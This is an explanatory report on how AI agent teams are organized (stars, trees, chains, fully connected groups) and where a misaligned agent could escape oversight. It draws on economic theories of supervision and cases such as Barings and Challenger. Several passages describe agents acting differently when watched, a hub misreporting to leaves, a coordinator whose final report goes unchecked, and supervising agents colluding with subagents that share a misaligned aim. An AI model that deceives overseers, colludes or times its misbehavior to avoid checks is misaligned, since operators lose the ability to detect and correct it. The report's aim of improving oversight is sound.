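# Where misaligned behavior can hide in hierarchical and flat organizations of AI agents

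## What are hierarchical and flat agent organizations, and when is misbehavior hidden?

An AI agent is a large language model with a role, tools and a task that it works on over many steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes this work as a loop in which the model plans, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and starts again. A multi-agent system is two or more agents that can affect each other's actions or knowledge.

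In a hierarchical organization of AI agents, one or more coordinators assign work to the agents below them and receive their reports. In a flat organization, agents of equal rank communicate directly and none is in charge. In either, an agent may be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Its position in the organization partly determines how much damage it can do and who is likely to notice.

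### The parts of an agent team

A coordinator, also called an orchestrator, manager or lead, splits a task into parts, gives each subagent one part, and assembles the results they report back. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) built such a team from one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. The manager reads the task, explores the existing code, divides the work into eight modules and hands one to each coder. The coders have no channel to one another.

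Each agent in the team has its own conversation with the underlying model, and no agent can read another's reasoning or history. Information passes between agents only through messages and a shared workspace. A message is text that arrives in the recipient's queue and prompts its next action. The workspace is a folder that holds the team's code and documents, and every agent with file tools can open it. In the basic version of the nine-agent team, agents send no free-form messages, and the manager coordinates entirely through the assignments it hands out.

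Teams are attractive because they can work on many parts of a job at once, but they do not always help. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared teams with single agents on six kinds of task. The results for teams ranged from an 81 percent improvement on financial analysis, which divides easily, to a 70 percent decline on a planning task in which each step depends on the one before.

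Running several agents at once is now fairly common. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 10 percent of users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and office work, manage three or more agents concurrently at some point each week. In many of these cases, the human user presumably coordinates the agents. Much larger teams run with far less human involvement. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), about 10,000 agents worked concurrently to solve that problem, and the effort took 88 hours and 2.7 million messages. That is roughly 30,000 messages an hour, far too many for people to read as they arrive. OpenAI reports that it kept its usual monitoring and isolation in place throughout.

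Such teams are still concentrated in a few fields. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few outside software development were deliberately connecting agents into coordinated systems. Many companies had several agents that interacted only by accident, through a shared calendar or document.

### Four shapes, and a team of nine

A graph is a convenient way to describe who can communicate with whom. Each agent is a point, and each channel between two agents is a link. Four shapes come up repeatedly, and *Topology Matters* (2025) gives exact definitions of all of them:

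- In a chain, each agent has a link to the one before it and the one after it.
- In a star, one central agent (the hub) has a link to every other agent (the leaves), and the leaves have no links among themselves.
- In a tree, every agent except the one at the top has a single parent, and may have children of its own.
- In a fully connected group, every agent has a link to every other.

A chain, star or tree of *n* agents has *n* − 1 links, while a fully connected group has *n*(*n* − 1)/2, one for each pair of agents. A team of nine therefore has 8 links as a star and 36 as a fully connected group. The table shows how many of those links an agent can observe, assuming it sees only the messages it sends or receives. The nine-agent tree has a coordinator at the top, two middle coordinators below it, and three workers under each of those.

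| Shape (nine agents) | Links | Seen by the best-connected agent | Seen by the least-connected agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Star | 8 | 8 (the hub) | 1 (any leaf) |
| Tree | 8 | 4 (a middle coordinator) | 1 (any worker) |
| Fully connected group | 36 | 8 | 8 |

In the star, the hub sees every message, so it can observe the leaves well. Each of the eight leaves sees only its own exchange with the hub, which shows it a small part of the hub's behavior. The leaves cannot compare what they see. If the hub misreports one leaf's findings to a second leaf, the second has nothing to check the report against.

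The tree has as many links as the star, but the coordinator at the top sees only two of them. The work of all six workers reaches the coordinator through the two agents in the middle. A chain limits what agents see even further. In the five-agent chains of *Corrupting Ties* (2026), a study of how bias spreads through agent teams, each agent receives only the decision and justification of its immediate predecessor, so earlier information reaches later agents only if each agent in between passes it on.

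In the fully connected group, every agent has eight potential observers and no position is as sheltered from observation as the hub of a star, but no agent has the job of watching. What agents can observe also depends heavily on how the group communicates. If agents write to each other privately, each message has only one reader besides its sender, and every agent cannot see the messages on 28 of the 36 links. If they use a common channel, every agent can read every message.

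A shared workspace also makes links harder to count. Reid and colleagues treat any channel through which one agent can affect another as a link, including reading and writing the same files. By this definition, the manager and eight coders in Srinivasan and colleagues' paper form a star only in how work is assigned, because any coder could inspect any other coder's module through the common folder, whether or not it does.

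Real systems mix these shapes. Zhang's (2026) survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, found six recurring forms of team, and production systems typically combine two or three of them. Kim and colleagues define a hybrid team as a star with some extra links between the leaves. The programming tool Claude Code offers both a purer hierarchy and a mixture. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, its subagents mainly return results to the agent that launched them, whereas the members of its experimental "agent teams" have a lead but also message each other and take work from a shared task list. OpenAI's mathematics agents communicated freely within their groups, and the company then used Codex to gather the most useful insights from each group and pass them on.

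### What researchers mean by "hierarchical"

Papers use "hierarchical" for quite different designs, which makes results hard to compare. In *Beyond Self-Talk* (2025), a survey by Yan, Zhou and colleagues of how agents communicate, it means layers, with higher-level agents responsible for strategy and lower-level agents for execution. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2024), it means a leader with one or more followers. Papers can also classify the same system differently. *Beyond Self-Talk* classifies ChatDev, a simulated software company, as hierarchical because its designers, coders and testers work under senior management agents, while *ST-EVO* (2026) classifies it as a chain because the work passes from one role to the next.

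The most consequential mismatch is in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which defines a hierarchical team as a tree with a single agent at the root and finds that such teams withstand a faulty member better than flat or linear ones. But one of the two hierarchical systems tested consists of two debaters and a judge, and the other has agents that propose solutions and a critic that evaluates them. Huang and colleagues attribute the resilience to the agent at the top, which always receives several versions of the same answer and can compare them. The project manager in the nine-agent star receives only one version of each module, because each coder works on a different one, so the protection a judge provides may not carry over to a manager.

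Part of the confusion comes from treating authority and communication as the same thing. Kim and colleagues distinguish communication, which is passing messages, from coordination, which is directing other agents' work. Moore (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems*, likewise points out that control may be hierarchical even when message passing is not. Srinivasan and colleagues tested such a team. Its nine agents had a group chat that all could read and post to, while the manager still assigned the work and settled disputes. The team was therefore a hierarchy in authority but a fully connected group in communication.

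### Leverage, visibility and coverage

An agent's position has two distinct properties, leverage and visibility. Leverage is how much the agent can change the team's final output or actions. Visibility is how much of its conduct is observed by someone able and willing to act on it. A leaf in the star of nine has modest leverage, since it controls one module of eight, and high visibility, since everything it reports goes to the hub. The hub has high leverage because it decides how to divide the work, what each leaf knows and what the final result contains. It has low visibility because no other agent sees more than a small part of these decisions.

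An agent's influence over a group's decision depends on both its links to other agents and the rule for reaching that decision. In *Corrupting Ties*, the fully connected teams decide by majority vote, while the stars and chains leave the final decision to one designated agent. A member of a nine-agent group that votes has one vote in nine, plus whatever influence its arguments have on the others. The last agent in a chain may have fewer links than any member of that group and still decide the outcome alone.

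A design can also reduce harm without making the remaining harm easier to see. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) examined teams in which communication broke down, for example because a message never arrived. In a matched set of runs, sequential and hierarchical teams failed about 95 percent of the time and flat teams only 32 percent, largely because the flat design gave evidence a second route to its destination. However, 52 percent of the flat teams' failures were silent, meaning nothing signaled that anything had gone wrong, compared with about 18 percent in the other two designs. Silent failures therefore made up about 17 percent of all runs in every design. The flat design prevented most of the noticeable failures but almost none of the silent ones. These were communication faults and not misconduct, so the numbers may not carry over to misaligned agents, but they show that a low failure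 rate does not mean the remaining failures are easy to detect.

Oversight also requires more than observation. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that a person overseeing an AI system needs the power to change what happens, sufficient knowledge of the situation, control over their own attention and actions, and the intention to reduce the risk. The paper is about human overseers, but the same conditions can help us judge whether one agent can oversee another. A coordinator may receive a report and fail to recognize that it is wrong. A leaf may recognize that the hub's instructions are harmful but have nobody to tell except the hub. An agent that understands a problem and could fix it may leave it to the others, a tendency known as diffusion of responsibility.

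In Claude Code's agent teams, a message can pass through a coordinator without scrutiny. A teammate working in planning mode sends its finished plan to the lead for approval, but according to Anthropic's documentation, the software approves the plan as soon as the request arrives, without the lead reviewing it. The teammate's later edits and commands still go through the normal permission prompts, so there is a check, but not at the lead's approval step, where the hierarchy suggests it would be.

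For this reason it helps to measure oversight coverage, the share of agents, messages and actions that some overseer actually checks. The organization's structure affects how much work coverage takes. To read every message in the star of nine, an overseer needs only the hub's mailbox, as long as the copy comes from the messaging system and not from the hub's own account. In the fully connected group with private messages, the overseer needs eight of the nine mailboxes, because any two agents left out could be writing to each other. Misbehavior is hidden when no one checks the place where it happens, or when those who see it cannot recognize it or will not act.

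### Misaligned agents, faulty agents and sound agents in bad teams

Three situations can produce the same bad output but call for different responses. In the first, one misaligned agent works among aligned ones. Its behavior may depend on whether it is being watched, so a clean inspection is weak evidence that it behaves well when unwatched. In the second, an agent is merely faulty and makes mistakes that serve no aim. Random checks work well here because the errors do not depend on whether the agent is being checked. In the third, the team's output is bad although no member is misaligned. Srinivasan and colleagues found this when their agents kept to their assigned modules and none took responsibility for the safety of the whole. Inspecting the members of such a team one at a time may reveal no problem.

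Most experiments on these questions use deliberately faulty agents as stand-ins for misaligned ones, because researchers have no ready supply of agents they know to be misaligned. When researchers plant a fault, they also know which agent is responsible, can set how often it errs, and can run the same team without the fault for comparison. Huang and colleagues planted faults either by rewriting an agent's instructions so that it made mistakes or by inserting errors directly into its messages. They planted one faulty agent at a time and did not tell the others.

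But a planted fault leaves out much of what makes misalignment worrying. The experimenter sets the rate of inserted errors, and it doesn't change with the stakes or with who is watching. Among the agents with rewritten instructions, those running on GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, gradually lost track of their role and followed their teammates' requests to correct the mistakes. An agent with an aim of its own might not give in so easily, and it might choose when to misbehave. In all six systems that Huang and colleagues tested, the faulty agent was a worker, such as a coder, debater or solver, and never the agent that delivered the final answer. Their finding that hierarchies are resilient therefore does not cover a hierarchy with the fault at the top.

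## How do hierarchies and groups of equals supervise their members?

Economists developed much of the theory of supervision between the 1960s and the 1980s. They wanted to know what limits the size of firms, and why most firms have managers over workers instead of partners who share the work and the profits. Their models are about people, but teams of AI agents face the same two problems, which are getting accurate information to the decision-makers in a hierarchy and getting members of a group of equals to make the effort to check each other.

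### Control loss and the span of control

Oliver Williamson's 1967 article "Hierarchical control and optimum firm size" starts from the fact that messages change as people pass them on. Williamson drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett. In one, eighteen people each copied the previous person's sketch, starting from a drawing of an owl, and the last sketch was recognizably a cat. Bartlett's subjects often believed they had passed on everything important. In a hierarchy, instructions pass down and reports pass up through this kind of chain. Williamson called the deterioration in both directions control loss.

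*The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) restates Williamson's model, in which a subordinate effectively satisfies a fraction *a* of a superior's intentions. Williamson assumed that *a* is the same at every level and that no later level repairs an earlier error, so *a*ⁿ of the original intention survives *n* hand-offs. If each manager has *s* subordinates (the span of control), a firm of *N* workers has log*ₛ* *N* hand-offs between the top and the workers.

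The table applies this to 64 workers. Its last column gives the value of *a* at which each design performs as well as the span of four with *a* = 0.9.

| Span of control | Managers | Hand-offs to the top | Share surviving if *a* = 0.9 | *a* needed to match a span of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63 | 6 | 0.53 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 21 | 3 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 8 | 9 | 2 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 64 | 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.73 |

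Wider spans look better on every count if *a* stays the same, but *a* probably falls as spans widen. A manager with eight subordinates has half as much time for each as a manager with four, and will probably misunderstand more of what they report and explain less of what they should do. If doubling the span lowers *a* from 0.9 to below about 0.85, the wider hierarchy loses more than it gains. Choosing a span therefore requires both the formula and a measurement of how quickly supervision gets worse as managers take on more subordinates.

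Williamson held that control loss occurs even when subordinates fully share their superiors' objectives, and that it is worse when they do not.

Marris and Mueller disputed the claim that losses multiply, arguing in 1980 that effective monitoring can correct errors along the way. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reply that a copy cannot be more faithful than the version it was made from. This is true when each level hears only from the next. But a top manager who inspects some of the workers' output directly gets that information through one hand-off instead of three, and can compare it with the official reports to find out how much they are losing.

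They extend the model by letting the quality of communication vary over time. They conclude from a computer simulation that every organization, hierarchical or not, eventually becomes uncontrollable, meaning that the superior has too little reliable information left to diagnose what is wrong. Whether this is inevitable depends on the simulation's assumptions. Either way, a superior who relies on reports to judge the quality of reports may not notice when this happens.

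### Checks that subordinates cannot predict

Williamson treated *a* as a given number. Calvo and Wellisz (1978) asked what makes subordinates do their work, and reached a different conclusion about firm size. *The Theory of the Firm*, a survey by Holmstrom and Tirole (1987), gives a simplified version of Calvo and Wellisz's model.

Each employee either works or idles, and working takes effort worth *g*. A manager with *s* subordinates checks each of them with probability 1/*s*, and a check always reveals whether the employee is working. An employee caught idling loses the wage *w*, so working is worthwhile only if *w*/*s* is greater than *g*. With four subordinates per manager, the wage has to be more than 4*g*, and with eight, more than 8*g*. A firm with more subordinates per manager employs fewer managers but has to pay everyone more because checks are rarer.

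Managers can idle too, and an idle manager checks nobody, so everyone below idles as well. In the 64-worker firm with a span of four, one idle manager just below the top leads to 4 more idle managers and 16 idle workers. With a span of eight, one at the same level leads to 8 idle workers. The model assumes that the person at the top works.

If the wages are right, supervision in this model is as good in a tall hierarchy as in a short one, provided that employees cannot tell when someone is monitoring them. Calvo and Wellisz found that the height of a hierarchy does not limit the firm's size under this condition, but that it may if employees can tell. The finding of no limit is contested. Holmstrom and Tirole warn that conclusions about size are very sensitive to how one models supervision, and van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn cite a 1981 paper by Camacho and White as a mathematical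 refutation. The value of unpredictable monitoring is easier to accept, since an employee who knows when a check will come only needs to work then.

The theory also gives no general rule for where in a hierarchy spans should be widest. In Holmstrom and Tirole's simplified model, they widen toward the top. Keren and Levhari's *The Optimum Span of Control in a Pure Hierarchy* (1979) minimizes the cost of wages and slow decisions, and finds that spans should widen toward the bottom.

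### Approval in series and in parallel

Supervisors also decide which proposals go ahead, and they make mistakes. Sah and Stiglitz (1985), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, compared two ways of combining the decisions of two fallible screeners. In their hierarchy, both screeners must approve a proposal, and the second sees only what the first has approved. In their polyarchy, either screener can approve a proposal, and whatever one rejects goes to the other.

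Suppose each screener passes a particular kind of proposal with probability *p*, and their errors are independent. Two screeners in series pass it with probability *p*², and two in parallel pass it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)². The difference, 2*p*(1 − *p*), is the probability that the screeners disagree, which is the only case where the two arrangements produce different results.

The difference between the two arrangements depends heavily on how independently the screeners decide. If their decisions on this kind of proposal have a correlation of *ρ*, the probability that both pass it rises to *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*), and the difference shrinks to 2*p*(1 − *p*)(1 − *ρ*). The table shows the effect for screeners who each pass 30 percent of bad proposals and 80 percent of good ones.

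| Arrangement | Correlation | Bad proposals approved | Good proposals approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One screener | – | 30% | 80% |
| Both must approve | 0 | 9% | 64% |
| Both must approve | 0.5 | 19.5% | 72% |
| Either may approve | 0 | 51% | 96% |
| Either may approve | 0.5 | 40.5% | 88% |
| Either arrangement | 1 | 30% | 80% |

If the two screeners' verdicts are independent, requiring both to approve cuts the share of bad proposals that get approved from 30 to 9 percent, but it also rejects more than a third of the good ones. At a correlation of 0.5 between their verdicts, the reduction in bad approvals is half as large. At a correlation of 1, the second screener always repeats the first one's verdict and adds no protection. Two copies of one AI model with the same instructions and evidence could come close to a correlation of 1.

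The better arrangement depends on whether proposals that split the screeners are worth approving on average. Sah and Stiglitz show that if good and bad proposals are equally common and the stakes are equal, parallel approval is better when a screener is more likely to reject a good proposal than to accept a bad one. Here a screener rejects 20 percent of good proposals and accepts 30 percent of bad ones, so series approval is better.

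Higher stakes strengthen the case for series approval, up to a point. Suppose a good proposal gains 1, a bad one loses 10, and the two are equally common. For each pair of one good and one bad proposal, two independent screeners in series produce an expected loss of 0.26. Three produce an expected gain of 0.24, and four a gain of 0.33. A fifth reduces the gain to 0.30, because five screeners together reject two thirds of the good proposals. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) works out the best number of screeners more generally, including the cost of each evaluation.

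Parallel approval becomes very permissive in a large group. If an agent in a fully connected group of nine needs only one colleague's approval and can ask all eight, a bad proposal gets through 94 percent of the time, even though each colleague would reject it 70 percent of the time. A group of equals can instead let any member veto a proposal. Sah and Stiglitz show that a polyarchy with this rule approves exactly the same proposals as a hierarchy in which everyone must accept them. Unlike parallel approval, the veto requires members to tell one another what they have rejected.

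All these figures assume that screeners are equally strict in every arrangement, but Sah and Stiglitz give a reason to doubt this. In their model, screeners should be stricter in parallel than in series, because in parallel nobody rechecks an approval and some proposals have already been rejected by another screener. In series, each screener knows that a colleague also examines the proposal. Adding a second approver may therefore make the first more lenient. If two independent screeners in series each passed 55 percent of bad proposals, together they would let through about as many as a single screener who passes 30 percent.

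### When the supervisor sides with the subordinate

The supervisor discussed so far is honest but makes mistakes. In Jean Tirole's 1986 article "Hierarchies and Bureaucracies", the supervisor may have a reason to hide findings. A principal, such as the owner of a firm, employs a worker and a supervisor who observes the worker. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof of how productive the worker could be and sometimes learns nothing, and can conceal proof but not forge it. If the proof would lead the principal to demand more work for the same pay, the worker gains by paying the supervisor to report finding nothing.

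A supervisor that reports "nothing found" may therefore have found nothing, or may have kept quiet about what it found. In the simplest version of the model, the principal can prevent the bargain by paying the supervisor at least as much for the evidence as the worker would pay to suppress it. Honest supervision therefore costs the principal more when the worker has more to hide.

Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, add a second kind of bargain, in which the worker pays the supervisor not to look at all. They find that the principal can ignore this possibility when supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. A record of which checks took place would reveal a supervisor who had stopped looking, but detecting one who had looked and then kept quiet would require a second look at the same work.

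Supervisors can also exaggerate faults. Holmstrom and Tirole distinguish hard evidence, which others can verify, from soft evidence, which rests on the supervisor's word. A supervisor has a reason to exaggerate when the evidence is soft and the supervisor's pay depends on the number of faults found. One remedy is a quota that fixes how many penalties or rewards the supervisor can hand out, so that inventing extra faults achieves nothing. But a quota also gives the supervisor less reason to find out who deserves a penalty or reward.

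### Free riding among equals

In a group of equals, everyone shares the job of checking, so it may not get done. Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz described the underlying problem in 1972. When several people produce something together and nobody can tell who contributed what, each has a reason to contribute too little.

The same logic applies to mutual monitoring. Suppose nine partners share their profits equally, and an hour spent checking a colleague's work costs the checker 1 and saves the partnership 5. The partnership gains 4 overall, but the checker bears the whole cost and receives only a ninth of the benefit, about 0.56, so each self-interested partner leaves the checking to the others.

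Holmstrom proved in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that under any rule for dividing a team's earnings, some member gains by slacking alone when everyone is working at the most efficient level. The theorem assumes that pay can depend only on the team's total output, that members care only about their own pay and effort, and that the team pays out exactly what it earns. Border (2004), in notes also titled *Moral hazard in teams*, fills in the details of the proof.

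Suppose everyone is working at the efficient level and one member slacks just enough to lower output by a dollar. At that level, the effort saved is worth about a dollar to that member, so the rule must cut their pay by at least a dollar to deter slacking. Since nobody knows who slacked, it must cut the pay of each of the nine by a dollar, or nine dollars in all. But a team that pays out everything it earns can cut total pay by only one dollar, the amount output fell.

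The solution is to let the team forfeit money. Each member receives a fixed bonus if output reaches the efficient level and nothing if it falls short, so one person's slacking costs everyone the whole bonus. The forfeited money has to go to someone outside the team, or the members would share it. *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) showed that this solution does not generally work when members dislike risk. Among rules that always pay everything to the team, the most widely effective in Rasmusen's analysis is a "massacre" contract, which punishes all members but one when output is low.

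Alchian and Demsetz proposed a monitor who observes what each member contributes, pays them accordingly and keeps what is left. Keeping the remainder gives the monitor a reason to monitor well, so no one else has to monitor the monitor. Holmstrom and Tirole object that in real firms, the people who monitor rarely keep the profits. Both solutions also add someone who is not an equal, either an outsider who collects the forfeited bonuses or a monitor who sets the others' pay.

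### Which assumptions hold for AI agents

Control loss carries over to AI agents most directly, because Williamson's argument does not depend on self-interest. But an AI agent can forward a file unchanged through any number of hand-offs, so *a* is 1 for exact copies. Loss occurs when an agent summarizes, which coordinators often have to do because a language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. If the original files remain available, an overseer can compare them with the summaries, whereas a manager who hears about a conversation third-hand usually has no record to check.

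Every check by an AI agent uses computing time and money, but an operator can start another checking agent in moments, whereas a firm has to find and train another manager. An AI coordinator's span of control therefore depends partly on budget. Human attention is still scarce. Even at ten seconds a message, it would take more than 80 people to keep up with OpenAI's mathematics agents.

Explanations based on self-interest apply only partly to AI agents. Agents earn no wages and have no leisure to protect, so higher pay, forfeited bonuses and rewards for informing have no obvious counterpart while a team is running. Developers can reward honest supervision during training, but it is uncertain whether agents will still supervise honestly in a later job. The outcomes that economists attribute to self-interest can still occur for other reasons. In Srinivasan and colleagues' experiments, agents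 left the safety of the whole product to others even though they had no reason to save effort. If this happens because no agent is responsible for overall safety, assigning that responsibility to one of them may help more than any incentive would.

Collusion may also be easier among agents than among people. In Tirole's analysis, the worker has to pay the supervisor to stay silent, and the principal can offer the supervisor more. A supervising agent and a subagent that share a misaligned aim can collude without payment, so the principal has no bribe to outbid. They are more likely to share such an aim if both run on the same AI model.

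The assumption that nobody can observe individual contributions often fails for AI agents, because an operator can record every message and tool use. These records provide hard evidence about each member of a flat group, but somebody still has to examine them. The operator can also choose at random which work to check, which satisfies Calvo and Wellisz's condition as long as the agents cannot tell from a task's contents that it is a test.

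The least safe assumption is that screeners judge independently. Copies of one model may make different random errors, and requiring approval from several copies in series catches many of those. But the copies are likely to share systematic blind spots, and a second copy offers little protection against them. This correlation matters most when the agents are misaligned. If a harmful proposal serves an aim that every copy shares, ten copies in series may approve it as readily as one. An overseer can lower the correlation by using a different model, giving the second screener different evidence, or running a program's tests as well as having an agent read its code.

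## Where has misconduct gone unseen in human organizations?

Researchers have used court files, wiretaps and company emails to reconstruct who dealt with whom in price-fixing rings, drug networks and a fraudulent energy company. Most of these records concern groups whose members knew they were breaking the rules together. The collapse of Barings Bank, where one trader deceived colleagues and head office, is closer to the case of a single misaligned agent among aligned ones.

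### Price-fixing in the electrical industry

In the 1950s, American makers of heavy electrical equipment secretly fixed prices. According to Open Science ASAP's *Review of "The Social Organization of Conspiracy"*, the case involved 40 manufacturers, including General Electric and Westinghouse, and more than 20 product lines. In a 1993 article, the sociologists Wayne Baker and Robert Faulkner studied three of the conspiracies, in switchgear, transformers and turbines. They reconstructed the networks from sworn testimony, linking two people when a witness said they had been in direct contact about the scheme.

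Organization theory predicts that lawful businesses will centralize simple, routine work and decentralize complex work. The conspirators did the reverse. The switchgear and transformer conspiracies involved fairly routine decisions but were decentralized, with a buffer between senior executives and the managers who ran the schemes day to day. The turbine conspiracy required more complicated decisions and was the most centralized. Baker and Faulkner concluded that the need for concealment shaped the networks more than efficiency did, although complexity also mattered because it drew senior executives into the turbine discussions.

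The strongest predictor of conviction was having many direct contacts within the conspiracy. Taking part in a decentralized conspiracy came next, followed by being a top executive in the turbine conspiracy and being a middle manager. High rank seems to have protected executives only where they left the meetings to subordinates.

Contacts are dangerous to a conspirator because each one is a possible witness. If each contact has an independent 10 percent chance of testifying, the chance that somebody testifies is 10 percent with one contact and 57 percent with eight. The hub of a star can still be hard to observe, because its contacts may not recognize misconduct. The electrical conspirators knew what they were involved in, but the leaves around a misaligned hub may see only ordinary-looking assignments. If they can't recognize a problem, eight of them give little more protection than one.

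The testimony may also have missed people at the top. General Electric maintained that its middle ranks had conspired without top executives knowing. Time's *The Price Fixing Case* reported that former employees, fired after their convictions, swore that a former president had encouraged the conspiracy and that the chairman at least knew of it. Both men denied it. A network built from testimony cannot settle such a dispute, because an executive who worked through one loyal subordinate would have few or no links in it.

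### Getting things done and staying hidden

Conspirators who communicate less leave less evidence, but they also find it harder to coordinate. In a 2007 article, Carlo Morselli, Cynthia Giguère and Katia Petit examined this trade-off by comparing a drug-importing network in Montreal with the network behind the September 11 attacks. The Montreal network had a busy core, and the hijackers' network had no comparable one. The researchers attributed this difference to how soon each group needed to act. Drug importers have to communicate often to arrange regular shipments and payments, while the hijackers were preparing for one distant event and could go longer without contact. The comparison illustrates this explanation but hardly tests it, because it covers only two networks, which differed in many other ways.

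The Montreal network also changed while police were watching it. Morselli and Petit (2007), in *Law-Enforcement Disruption of a Drug Importation Network*, used records from a two-year investigation in which police seized 11 shipments but arrested nobody until the final phase. Under this pressure the network decentralized, and different people became central. An overseer who mapped the network once and kept watching the same people would have missed part of this change. Morselli and Petit suggest that the network's flexibility, usually seen by researchers as a strength, may have contributed to its downfall.

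Ponce and Roldán (2017), in *How a cartel operates*, found a similar pattern in European Commission records of a price-fixing cartel among makers of graphite electrodes, which steelmakers use in furnaces. The cartel's network was decentralized, and few of the possible links between participants existed. They suggest that the cartel's designers limited communication for security. The participants were still not equals, because their rank in their own companies played a key part in how they organized meetings.

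None of these studies compares the conspirators with similar people doing honest work. Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, allows this comparison because investigators released emails about both its lawful business and its frauds. *The Paradox of Corrupt Networks* (Aven, 2015) tracked the emails of corrupt and legitimate projects over time. Among other measures, it used transitivity, the tendency for two people who both communicate with a third to communicate with each other. It found no difference in transitivity between the two kinds of project at the start, so an overseer relying on this measure could not have told them apart at that stage.

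The corrupt projects were all smaller than the legitimate ones, which makes it hard to separate the effects of corruption on communication from the effects of working in a smaller group. According to an *Erratum* (2018), the largest corrupt project had 171 members and the smallest legitimate one had 264. Every legitimate project was therefore at least 50% larger than any corrupt one, although the *Erratum* describes the sizes as comparable. Emails also leave out anything people chose to say only in person or by phone.

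### Barings and the separation of duties

Barings, a London merchant bank more than 230 years old, collapsed in February 1995 because of losses made by Nick Leeson, the general manager and head trader of its futures subsidiary in Singapore. The Board of Banking Supervision published the findings of the official inquiry that July in its *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995).

Leeson's authorized job was to profit from small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges by buying on one and selling the same amount on the other. This carries little risk, because a gain on one exchange offsets a loss on the other. For about two and a half years, Leeson instead made large unauthorized bets on which way the markets would move. *Not Just One Man*, a case study of the collapse, reproduces the inquiry's figures for what Leeson reported and what really happened.

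| Period | Reported profit | Actual loss | Total loss so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | £9 million | £21 million | £23 million |
| 1994 | £29 million | £185 million | £208 million |
| January–February 1995 | £19 million | £619 million | £827 million |

Leeson could hide the losses for so long because he also ran the back office, which records trades, settles them and checks them against outside statements. The staff who should have discovered the unauthorized trades worked for him, and managers in London relied on the back office's reports.

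Barings managers in London still had several chances to notice the losses. Kenneth Clarke, the finance minister, told Parliament that managers had sent money to Singapore without independently checking whether the requests were valid (Hansard, 1995). They apparently believed they were lending clients more than £300 million against only about £31 million in collateral. Some information on the account that hid the losses was available in London, but nobody analyzed it. Managers also failed to ask how a supposedly low-risk strategy could be so profitable. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995) adds that the authorized business helped hide the unauthorized trading because it also involved very large positions and large transfers of money.

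Leeson nominally reported to several managers, which weakened oversight because each could assume that another was watching him. The inquiry found that nobody in Barings accepted responsibility for his activities for the whole of 1994.

In August 1994, about six months before Barings collapsed, its internal auditors called Leeson's dual role "an excessive concentration of powers" and recommended that he give up four duties, including supervising the back office and signing off the bank reconciliations. A regional manager told them that Leeson would stop immediately, but he never gave up any of the duties, and according to *Not Just One Man*, no senior manager in London checked. The Independent reported that inspectors appointed by Singapore's government found that a London committee had told Leeson to reduce his positions but did nothing to ensure that he complied.

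The usual safeguard is separation of duties, which means that the person who carries out transactions should not also keep the records used to check them. A shop does this when someone other than the cashier compares the day's takings with the till receipts. An independent record-keeper produces a second account of events, so a false report creates a discrepancy that somebody can find. Adding a second approver works differently, because the approver may see only what the first person presents. Separation of duties fails if the two people collude or if nobody compares their accounts.

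In many agent teams, the coordinator also both directs the work and reports on it. An overseer who reads only its final report is in much the same position as the managers in London. A separate agent could check the report against logs that the coordinator cannot edit. Barings' managers said there was not enough work in Singapore for a full-time treasury and risk manager, but an operator can run a checking agent for only as long as needed.

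### Structural secrecy

Dangers can stay hidden in an organization even when nobody intends to deceive. In January 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals in a joint of one of its booster rockets had failed in unusually cold weather. Engineers had known for years that hot gas sometimes damaged these seals. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan used documents and interviews to examine why NASA had kept flying.

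Part of Vaughan's explanation is "structural secrecy", the way an organization's division of labor, hierarchy and rules for passing on information keep its members from understanding what is happening. The engineers who worked on the joint knew its history in detail, while most other people at NASA relied on the engineers' judgment. Before each flight, a series of reviews carried information from the contractors up to NASA's senior officials. Officials at higher levels had to consider more parts of the shuttle, so presentations on each part got shorter. A long record of damage and debate could reach senior officials as a brief statement that the risk was acceptable.

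This resembles the control loss that Williamson described, except that the message can stay accurate. A summary can correctly report that engineers judged a risk acceptable and still leave out the evidence that would have led its reader to disagree. Checking whether each summary matches the one below it would not reveal the problem, because each may accurately report what its author concluded.

On the evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching in the cold. They discussed it with NASA on a conference call linking three sites, so participants could not see who at the other sites looked worried. After NASA managers challenged the engineers' evidence, Thiokol's managers reversed the recommendation. The senior officials who made the final decision to launch never heard about the dispute.

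Vaughan argues that the NASA managers on the call were following the rules, which did not require them to report the issue further because they considered it resolved at their level. The presidential commission that investigated the accident criticized what it saw as a tendency at the managers' center to deal with serious problems internally instead of passing them on. More forthcoming managers might have prevented the launch if the commission was right. But if Vaughan was right, equally conscientious managers in their place could have made the same decision, and NASA needed to change its rules about which disagreements had to be reported to higher levels.

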